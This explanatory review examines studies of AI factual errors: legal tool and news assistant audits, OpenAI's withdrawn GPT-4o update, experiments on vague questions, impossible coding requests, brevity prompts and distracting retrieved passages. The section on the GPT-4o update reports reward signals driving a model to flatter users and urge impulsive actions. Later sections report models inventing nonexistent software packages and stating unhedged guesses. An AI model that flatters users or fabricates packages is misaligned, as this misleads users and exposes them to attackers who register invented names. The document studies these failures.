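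People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. A fourth evaluator independently checked 48 of them and agreed with the original label 85% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, so the rates below include some answers whose legal conclusion was true. They called an answer incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question, or gave correct information without a citation.

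| Tool | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 62% | 17% | 45% | 175 |

The fourth column gives hallucinated answers as a share of all answers except incomplete ones. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the third column, at 17%, largely because it gave fewer complete answers.

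The study began as a preprint. Magesh and colleagues updated it on 30 May 2024 to add Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which they had tested in the preceding week. Stanford HAI's summary of the preprint, *AI on Trial*, put that tool's rate at more than 34%, and the journal article gives 33%. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the tests appear to cover older versions of the products. The rates therefore describe the products as they were in spring 2024, and newer versions could be better or worse.

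For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of those.

That 45% includes problems other than factual error. The most common significant problem was sourcing (31%), which includes true statements with no link or the wrong link. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%. Abstention did little to reduce this risk, since the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions in the wider set, which included questions added by each broadcaster.

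Gemini's sourcing was much worse than that of the other three assistants, but it did not make noticeably more factual errors. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others, while all four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22%.

### Whether the search or the model was at fault

Some errors occurred even though the tool had found the right document. Westlaw's tool cited the US Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. A better search might not have prevented either mistake.

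In other cases, the search contributed to the error. The auditors asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case by a different judge and attributed it to Wilgarten, then implied in its next sentence that a third judge had written it. Magesh and colleagues blame both poor retrieval and poor use of the retrieved text. The question also had a false premise, so the product's search was not the only cause. However, answers to false-premise questions were the most accurate of the four categories.

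The EBU report describes the same mixture. When a broadcaster asked about bird flu, Copilot's answer cited an outdated BBC article, from 2006, for the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini's answer was that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. The report includes both patterns among the factual errors but does not count them separately.

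A citation is also weak evidence of where a claim came from. When asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited a Finnish broadcaster's Wikipedia page for part of its answer, but the page didn't contain the claim. ChatGPT may have answered from its training and added the link afterwards, or its search may have returned another page that it didn't cite. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and readers can't tell whether it searched for those answers.

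To separate these possibilities, auditors would need every passage the search returned. They could then check whether the passages contained sufficient context, and classify the error as a failure to retrieve that context or a failure to use it. The legal products are closed systems, so the Stanford team judged the causes of errors from the answers and the documents cited in them.

### Other explanations for the audit results

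Neither audit compared a product with and without its search step. Magesh and colleagues tested GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than the legal tools. But they also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", while the legal tools ran with their makers' own hidden instructions. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of retrieval with the effects of the prompt and the rest of the product. The two Thomson Reuters tools also owed part of their advantage to answering less often, and they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4 when the researchers counted only direct responses.

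Answer length is another possible explanation, which the researchers raise for Westlaw. If Westlaw's answers had as many errors per word as those of Lexis+ AI, their greater length would raise the share of complete answers that were hallucinated from 21% to about 31% (assuming errors occur independently). The actual share was 44%, so length could account for a little under half of the gap. Length can't explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, which had the shortest answers and the highest hallucinated share.

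In the news audit, the subject and wording of the questions could explain much of the variation in results. Not counting problems with sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had kept changing, so old articles gave different figures. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" (40%) and "Is climate change getting better?" (38%) are instead underspecified, because they leave the standard of judgement open. The audit is therefore partly a test of how systems handle vague questions, as well as of retrieval.

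The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". EBU suggests that this may explain why 54% of Gemini's answers credited a broadcaster without a matching link, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. The request may also have steered searches towards sites with nothing useful. When a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found no information on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. The prompt had narrowed the search, the search returned too little, and the model treated the lack of information as a denial. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the error.

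Repeated audits are hard to compare if the products change in between. The BBC had run a similar study with answers from December 2024, and in its own data the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% in the later round. By that round, the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants and the underlying models had changed, so the comparison gives a rough trend but does not show whether search improved.

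### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because it had made the model sycophantic. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, one of two explanations OpenAI published, appeared on 29 April. It describes how the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback when trying to improve the model's default personality, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

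OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

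This account fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which agreement rises when agreeing answers earn the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, and thumbs-up data score agreement 1 point above corrections. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs-up data 0.3, corrections come out 0.4 points ahead. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, agreement comes out 0.2 points ahead. For a base model that agrees 20% of the time, the theory's formula with β = 1 gives agreement rates of 14% and 23% respectively. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these are invented, but they illustrate how a new signal could reverse the direction of training even if the primary signal stayed the same.

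Something else in the update may have been responsible instead. The update also changed memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and used fresher training data, among other changes. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. Memory adds information about the user to the prompt, so a model could become more agreeable in use without any change in what its training rewarded.

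Withdrawing the update is good evidence that the package as a whole caused the problem. It doesn't show which component was responsible, because OpenAI removed them all at once. Three changes, each either present or absent, allow eight possible versions of the model, and users saw only the ones with none of the changes and with all three. OpenAI suspects that changes which had looked beneficial individually caused the problem in combination. Testing for such an interaction would require some of the other six versions.

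OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. Those tests could have supplied part of the answer, but the company had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update anyway.

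Neither account gives a rate of factual errors before or after the update. OpenAI describes behaviour that includes flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A model can do all of these without stating anything false, so the incident is better evidence that rewards can make a model too agreeable than that they make it less accurate. Researchers can test the effect on accuracy directly by training matched copies of a model for warmth and asking both copies factual questions.

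## Experiments that remove or restore information in the question

Researchers can compare a model's answers to two versions of the same question, one with a detail and one without. This can rule out the possibility that vague questions might produce more errors only because they tend to concern obscure facts.

### Deleting the name from a question

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person, place or thing it was about. Seventy-eight were general-knowledge questions, mostly from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The other 64 were specialist questions on medicine and law, or came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Five open-weight models answered both versions: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring the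 answers.

Each version therefore received 710 replies, which divide as follows.

| Reply | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
| Wrong | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |

When the referent was missing, selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer did not rise, because the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time.

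The published figures explain why the total number of wrong answers was slightly lower for the vague questions. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It got only the complete version right in 97 of these cases and only the vague version right in 20, so guessing added a net 77 wrong answers. In another 229 cases, the model answered the complete version but asked or declined when the referent was missing. About 106 of its answers to those complete versions were wrong, so asking or declining removed more wrong answers than guessing added.

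Asking also removed about 123 correct answers. A user could have recovered many of them by supplying the name, but the experiment ended after the first reply.

If a model declines some vague questions, the ones it still attempts may be harder or easier than the full set, so comparing the selective risks of 39.1% and 52.0% means comparing different sets of questions. But in the 469 cases where the model answered both versions, the error rate rose by 77 ÷ 469, or about 16 percentage points. The rise was therefore not a side effect of which questions the models answered.

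The effect varied a lot between models, although all five asked or declined at similar rates (32% to 36%). Selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Sadi and colleagues also report two odds ratios for the effect of removing the referent: 1.69 when all the answers are pooled, and 4.12 when the two versions of a given question are compared for a given model. They differ because the questions varied greatly in difficulty. A model that is almost certain to get a question right, or almost certain to get it wrong, will rarely change its result even if the odds quadruple, so the pooled odds change less.

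Specialist questions had a selective risk of 57.4%, compared with 34.0% for general ones. Removing the referent multiplied the odds of error by about the same factor in both groups, so vagueness and subject matter showed no interaction on the odds scale. This is only rough evidence about obscurity, because more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, where the difficulty comes from misleading questions rather than rare facts.

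### How the models worded their guesses

A guess does less harm if the user can tell it is a guess. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to vague questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but most wrong answers had no hedge, so wording was a poor guide to errors overall. The models scored an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half.

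A more useful warning would state the assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache". A text search found that only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to vague questions named an assumed referent or mentioned the missing context. The search may have missed unusual phrasings, but the true number is probably still small.

Sadi and colleagues link the guessing to Kalai and colleagues' argument that accuracy-only grading rewards guesses. Their results are consistent with that argument but do not test it, because every model received the same instructions and the study did not vary how training or grading treated abstention. The models also asked a question or declined to answer a third of the time, so any pressure to guess did not always lead to a guess.

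### Answer keys, missing options and changed labels

The raters compared every answer with a fixed key, so a true statement about another possible referent counted as wrong, as with "Lakota" in the Geronimo example. Some of the 245 answers to vague questions that were marked wrong may therefore be true of a different referent. The calculation with two readings predicts that such answers will account for nearly all of the added errors. Testing this would require checking each answer against every plausible referent.

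The edits also removed different amounts of information. Some shortened questions still strongly suggested one answer, while others barely narrowed down the possible answers. The results average over mildly and severely vague questions.

Fourteen questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, were unanswerable even in their complete form because they used phrases such as "Which of the following" but the prompts left out the options. When models attempted these questions, they were wrong 91.8% of the time on the complete versions and every time on the shortened ones. Excluding all fourteen lowers selective risk to 34.1% for complete questions and 48.8% for vague ones. The gap widens slightly, so the faulty questions did not cause it.

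The labelling errors matter more. Two raters each scored about half of the replies and agreed on 92.5% of the factual replies that both scored. Yet both had marked many clarification requests as wrong answers, although the study's rubric counts such requests as abstentions. The researchers noticed the errors during an audit, reviewed the replies with the help of an AI model, and changed 247 labels to abstention, 238 of them on replies to vague questions.

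The correction was reasonable, since "Which team do you mean?" is not a false claim. But if all 238 replies had counted as wrong, 68% of vague prompts would have produced a wrong answer instead of 34.5%. The finding that wrong answers did not become more common depends entirely on this change, which the researchers made after scoring. They published each original label beside the new one, so others can check their decisions.

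### Adding the missing details

Huang and colleagues made the reverse edit. They collected 3,824 questions from four benchmarks: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches), and HotpotQA and FRAMES (questions that require combining several facts). A small model, Qwen3-4B, classified each question as fully specified or underspecified. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, and the shares for the other two benchmarks fell in between.

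GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the underspecified questions in every benchmark. That comparison alone has the same weakness as the regression in *What Makes a Good Query?*, because those questions may have been harder in other ways. Huang and colleagues therefore had both models rewrite the underspecified questions to include the missing details. Each model then answered the other's rewrites.

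The researchers scored the answers in two ways. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the key. If the key is "12 February 1809" and the model answers "1809", all of the answer's words are in the key (a precision of 1) and a third of the key's words are in the answer (a recall of 1/3). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.5. For the other score, a language model judges whether the answer matches the key. The table gives both scores, in per cent, before and after rewriting.

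| Benchmark | GPT-4o, F1 | Gemini, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

F1 rose by 8 to 20 points in every case except Gemini on TriviaQA, where it fell by 1.6 points. Gemini's judge score rose on the same questions, so the fall may reflect longer or differently worded answers. Huang and colleagues expected little improvement on TriviaQA because quiz questions are meant to contain enough information to identify the answer.

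### Why the gain from rewriting is an upper bound

The models that rewrote the questions could see the correct answers and were told to write questions that those answers would settle "without dispute". A rewriter that knows the answer can add hints as well as missing details, and a user who doesn't know the answer could not write the same question. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their result as an upper bound on what clearer questions could achieve.

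They checked whether the rewrites gave away words from the answers. The word overlap between question and answer rose in most cases but stayed small, at about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple copying is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although the rewrites could still hint at an answer without using any of its words.

One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the reference answer is Almroth Wright, who developed a typhoid vaccine. Gemini answered Edward Jenner, who is known for the smallpox vaccine. Qwen3-4B classed the question as underspecified because the cause of death is contested. A rewrite that named typhoid would remove that uncertainty, but it would also remove most of the research the question requires. Any improvement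 would reflect both clearer wording and an easier task.

Other rewrites may fix errors in the benchmark more than errors in the model. A TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", but these are different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key lists Mendelssohn, so Gemini's answer of Wagner was marked wrong. A rewrite that mentions only Mendelssohn's piece should raise the score without making the model more reliable.

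A control experiment could separate these effects by having the same rewriters, with the same access to the answers, revise questions that were already complete. Any gain on those questions would show how much the hints contribute.

The classifier's errors also make these percentages a loose measure of the real share of vague questions. It was right about 71% of the time on 855 questions from existing datasets and 77% of the time on 150 questions that an expert had checked. If it wrongly flagged 23% of complete questions, it would class 23% of a benchmark as underspecified even if every question were clear. That is more than it flagged in TriviaQA, so its false alarm rate there must have been lower.

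The prompt also asked for a short list of answers, which gave a model little opportunity to ask what the user meant. Unlike Sadi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues could not distinguish a request for clarification from a wrong guess in their scores, so a rise in F1 means more matches with the answer key but not necessarily fewer false statements.

### Vague requests to research agents

In a deep research agent, a model runs a series of searches, reads the documents it finds and writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested how vague requests affect these agents.

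In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and reworded their questions whenever an answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits on scope (such as a period or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer (such as which criteria to compare).

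Wen and colleagues used a model to remove these kinds of detail from nearly 900 benchmark questions and checked the results by hand. DR Tulu, GPT-5.4 with the same search tools, and Tongyi DeepResearch answered both the complete and vague versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each report against the requirements in the complete question.

The reports met that original need much less well. Removing every applicable kind of detail lowered the scores of all three agents on all three benchmarks, by 26% to 65% of their original value. DR Tulu's average score on the ResearchQA benchmark fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms usually lowered scores more than removing only the preferences.

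One complete question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A user who wanted advice on tonsil surgery would have received a report that answered a different question, even if its citations were accurate.

The agents rarely asked for clarification. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked 13% to 18% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked at most 2% of the time. Instead, the agents filled in missing details themselves when they searched. More of their search terms appeared in neither the user's question nor anything they had already found. They also switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

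Sometimes an agent recognised that information was missing, stated an assumption and went ahead. For three of the four kinds of edit, the resulting reports lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of the agent noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the question is so vague that any guess is likely to be wrong, so this result does not show that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

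In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on requests that required calling a software tool. Removing a value that the tool needed reduced accuracy more than any other change they tested. The models tended to invent the missing value when they should not have called the tool.

### What a non-significant change means

The reports served the user's need less well, but their citations did not become clearly less reliable. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for. With the vaguest questions, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that underspecification "does not lead to more hallucination".

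That conclusion is too strong. A significance test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if vagueness had no effect. When this probability is high, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter.

Suppose researchers compare 300 pairs of reports, and the change in citation precision has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across the pairs. The standard error of the average change is 35/√300, or about 2 points. If the average fell by 2.1 points, as it did for GPT-5.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. The result would not be significant, yet a fall of 5 points would still be plausible. (The 300 and the 35 are invented for illustration.)

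To support a claim of no change, researchers would first choose the largest change that would not matter, say 3 points either way, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. Wen and colleagues report neither an interval for citation precision nor such a test. They note that they did not adjust their significance tests for multiple comparisons, which makes a fall easier to detect but cannot make up for a sample too small to measure the change precisely.

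### Intended answers and supported claims

Even a precise result on citations would not settle whether vague questions cause factual errors, because a document can support a false claim and a report can contain false claims with no citation. The measure also leaves out cases where an agent gave no final answer or cited nothing, and it covers only two of the three agents because Tongyi DeepResearch did not produce explicit citations.

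The choice of measure may explain why these studies seem to disagree. Sadi et al. and Huang et al. compared each answer with the one the question's author intended. Wen et al. similarly graded reports against the complete question, and they also found a large loss. Only their citation measure, which does not depend on what the user meant, showed no clear change.

In the earlier example with two readings, a grader with a fixed key marks 46% of answers wrong. A perfect check against sources would flag only the 10% that are false on the reading the model used, the same share as for a complete question. If vagueness mainly changes which question a model answers, it should therefore lower scores against the intended answer while the share of answers that sources support stays about the same.

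The difference could also come from the task, because research agents can look up facts, whereas the five models in Sadi and colleagues' study answered from memory. Leaving a name out of the question might make a fact harder to recall without making a document harder to read. To decide between these explanations, researchers could have models answer with and without search, then score each answer on whether it fits the question's intended meaning and whether every claim is true.

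### Requests that assume something false

Adding detail fixes an underspecified question but not one with a false premise. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used 270 impossible programming requests to study false premises. Some required something mathematically impossible, while others named software that does not exist. They also wrote 91 control requests by changing impossible tasks slightly to make them possible, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one.

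Seventeen open-weight models responded to 54% of the impossible requests with what the researchers call hallucinated code, meaning code that relies on something nonexistent or impossible. This includes replies that warn that a package may not exist but write the code anyway. The models refused 31% of the requests and handled the remaining 15% in another sound way, such as by correcting a misspelled package name.

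The models rarely made such errors on the control requests, answering 95% correctly and wrongly refusing only one of 1,547. General difficulty with programming therefore cannot explain most of the failures on impossible requests, and the low refusal rate did not reflect a sensible balance between caution and helpfulness.

The models hallucinated most often when asked to use invented packages presented as part of npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. They wrote code for the nonexistent package in 94% of replies, although this category contained only 12 requests. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", for instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such replies can do more harm than broken code, because an attacker could register the invented name and wait for people to install it. When the request misspelled the name of a real package,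 the models wrote hallucinated code only 14% of the time.

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. The hallucination rate on those requests was 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For invented software, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A theorem that rules out an algorithm may appear many times in the training data, but few pages there would mention that a particular package does not exist. Size may not explain all of the difference between the groups, because many of the small models were also older, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that stores parameters less precisely.

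About two-thirds of the hallucinated replies contained no warning. This figure is approximate, because a human rater and the model that labelled the replies agreed on this kind of detail only 67% of the time. Sadi and colleagues found a similar share of unhedged errors, but the remedy differs. A model can clarify a vague question by asking "Which chief do you mean?", whereas a request for an invented package needs a correction or a check against the registry. Errors about invented packages are also easier to confirm, because the package does not exist under any reading of the request.

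### Instructions to be brief

A prompt can also affect accuracy by limiting the length of the answer. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this with questions based on satirical articles and similar material. They asked, for example, which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the National Rally party won the elections. The story was invented, so the right response was to reject it.

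Each model received 446 questions with an instruction such as "answer the question in a few words" and 430 with a neutral instruction or none. Three of the 17 models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the replies by majority vote. Eleven models resisted the false stories significantly less well when told to be brief, with a drop of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

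This result does not show that short answers are generally less accurate, because every question in the comparison was based on an invented or misleading story. A model can give the false answer "Italy" in one word, but it needs a sentence or more to explain that the story is satire. A length limit may therefore favour the false answer, which it would not do for a question like "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" The researchers suggest a similar explanation but did not test it, which they could have done by telling models that "This did not happen" was an acceptable reply on its own. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and did not use extended reasoning before answering.

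Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite effect on a different kind of task. He gave 31 models 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading comprehension and common sense, and selected 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then told seven models to keep their answers short, for example under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, from about 40% to 67%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

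The choice of problems makes the gain hard to interpret. Suppose a large model would solve a problem under seven out of ten reasonable prompts, but the standard prompt is one of the three that fail. Hakim's selection favours such problems, so almost any new prompt would improve the model's results, whether or not it mentioned length. This could also explain the small drop for small models, since the selection favoured problems on which they had done unusually well. Running the short prompts on all 1,485 problems, or comparing them with reworded prompts that set no length limit, would show how much of the gain came from brevity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the large models' deficit grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points even among the selected problems.

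Instructions to be brief also appear in the experiments on vague questions. Sadi and colleagues told their models to answer "accurately and concisely", and Huang and colleagues asked for "a concise response". Both versions of each question came with the same instruction, so the instruction alone cannot explain the difference in results. But it may have made the models less likely to ask what the user meant or to state an assumption, and they might ask for clarification more often in an ordinary conversation without that instruction.

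## Experiments that change the retrieved passages

If researchers change only the retrieved passages and the model makes more errors, a harder question can't be the reason. A retrieved passage could still cause errors by lacking the answer, containing something that resembles it, contradicting it, or making the prompt longer.

### One question under six conditions

A full comparison has six conditions. Amiraz and colleagues give the example question "What movie has the song on the road again?" The expected answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, for which Willie Nelson wrote the song.

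| Added to the prompt | Example | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | The question alone | What the model can recall |
| A passage with the answer | Nelson wrote the song after the executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* approached him | Whether the model can use the answer |
| A related passage without the answer | Nelson's "Always on My Mind" featured in the 1982 film *The Soldier* | The effect of resemblance to the question |
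| An unrelated passage | A paragraph about coral reefs | The effect of useless but readable text |
| Random text | Shuffled words or blank spaces | The effect of length with little meaning |
| A passage with a false answer | The song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* | Whether the model repeats a false claim |

Suppose a model answers 40% of such questions correctly with no passage, 80% with the answer in the passage, 35% with an unrelated passage and 20% with a related one. Successful retrieval raises accuracy by 40 percentage points. An unrelated passage lowers it by 5 points and a related one by 20, so resemblance to the question accounts for 15 of those 20 points. As with vague questions, researchers also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

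Errors are harder to interpret when the retrieved passage contains a false answer. If the prompt requires the model to answer from the documents, the answer "Smokey and the Bandit II" agrees with the passage but is false. Under the definitions in *HalluLens*, it would be a factual error but not a hallucination.

### Why random passages seemed to help

Early experiments found that irrelevant text makes language models less accurate. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. For example, a problem about how many apples Lucy bought might gain a sentence about her neighbour's age. The problem still contains everything the model needs, so missing information can't explain a new error. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran and colleagues (2024)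 trained a model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages so that it would learn to ignore the irrelevant ones.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) then reported in *The Power of Noise* that irrelevant text could help. When they added passages drawn at random from about 21 million in Wikipedia, accuracy rose by up to 35%. These "random documents" were ordinary readable text, so they belong with the unrelated passages in the table above.

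The type of passage explains part of the conflict. Cuconasu and colleagues also found that related passages without the answer lowered accuracy. Their example pairs a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse with a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse. A model can easily copy a colour from that passage, whereas an unrelated passage, such as one about coral reefs, contains nothing that looks like an answer.

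Position mattered as well. The gain appeared when the passage with the answer came right before the question and the random passages came earlier.

The models and their settings explain the rest. The four models each had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to 4-bit precision to save memory. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted strings. A reply that began "According to the provided document, the song 'On the Road Again' appears in" would probably have hit the limit before it reached the film's title.

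Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment with the original settings and found the same gain. They then used newer models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5), put the prompt in the chat format the models were trained on, raised the limit to 100 tokens and dropped the five-token instruction. With these changes, accuracy without the random passages improved, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several models and shrank substantially for Llama 3.

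Mazuryk and colleagues also found that cut-off and malformed replies accounted for a substantial share of the errors. The random passages may therefore have changed the form of the replies more than the models' ability to find the answer. This is a good reason not to pad prompts with random text, but it doesn't show that random text is always harmless. The reproduction also included no models newer than 2024.

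### How to measure distraction

Calling a passage "related" leaves open how much harm it does. Amiraz and colleagues measure this by giving a model one question and one passage without the answer. They instruct the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

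The score ranges from 0, when the model is certain to decline, to 1, when it is certain to answer. Measuring it takes little compute because the model processes the prompt without writing a reply. To make sure that a passage lacked the answer, the researchers searched it for the answer's exact words and used a second model to check whether the passage implied the answer.

The score counts any answer, including a correct one that the model remembers from training. Amiraz and colleagues reply that a well-known fact would raise the scores of all passages for that question by a similar amount, so the score can still rank those passages. This is reasonable, but a score of 0.8 on one question is then hard to compare with 0.8 on another.

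They tested passages from ordinary search and passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to order. The written passages were of four types:

- a closely related topic, such as the birth date of Lincoln's son;
- a hypothetical or different setting in which the answer would change, such as anniversary customs in ancient Rome;
- a wrong answer that the passage denies, as in "It is a common misconception that…";
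- a wrong answer with a disclaimer, as in "The pyramids may have been built by…".

Of the four types of passage, those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average, and those on a related topic were the least. The sentence about Robert Lincoln is therefore a mild example. A more distracting passage described it as a popular misconception that "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, gave that film as its answer, although the prompt also contained a passage with the correct answer.

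One passage had a distracting effect of 0.97 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 0.31 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But across many passages, the order from most to least distracting was similar for different models. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is largely a property of the passage. Their results support this for the order of the passages, but the size of the effect can depend on the model.

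### Whether better search returns more harmful passages

The most distracting passages usually came from ordinary search followed by reranking, in which a second model rescores the top results. Among passages without the answer, those ranked higher were more distracting than those ranked lower, and the top ones were even more distracting after reranking. Passages rank highly when they look like answers to the question, and that resemblance can also mislead the model that reads them.

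Better search can still reduce errors overall, because it finds the answer more often. As an invented example, suppose a weak search tool finds the answer for half of all questions and a better one finds it for 70%. The model is right 80% of the time when it has the answer. When it doesn't, it is right 20% of the time with the weak tool's results and only 13% with the better tool's, which are more distracting. Overall accuracy still rises from 50% to about 60%, even though each bad passage does more harm.

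For about 48% of questions, a method other than ordinary search produced the most distracting passage. One such method subtracted the answer's numerical representation from the question's to search for text that was close to the question but far from its answer. Its passages were less distracting on average than those from ordinary search, but it added some difficult cases.

### A distracting passage beside the right one

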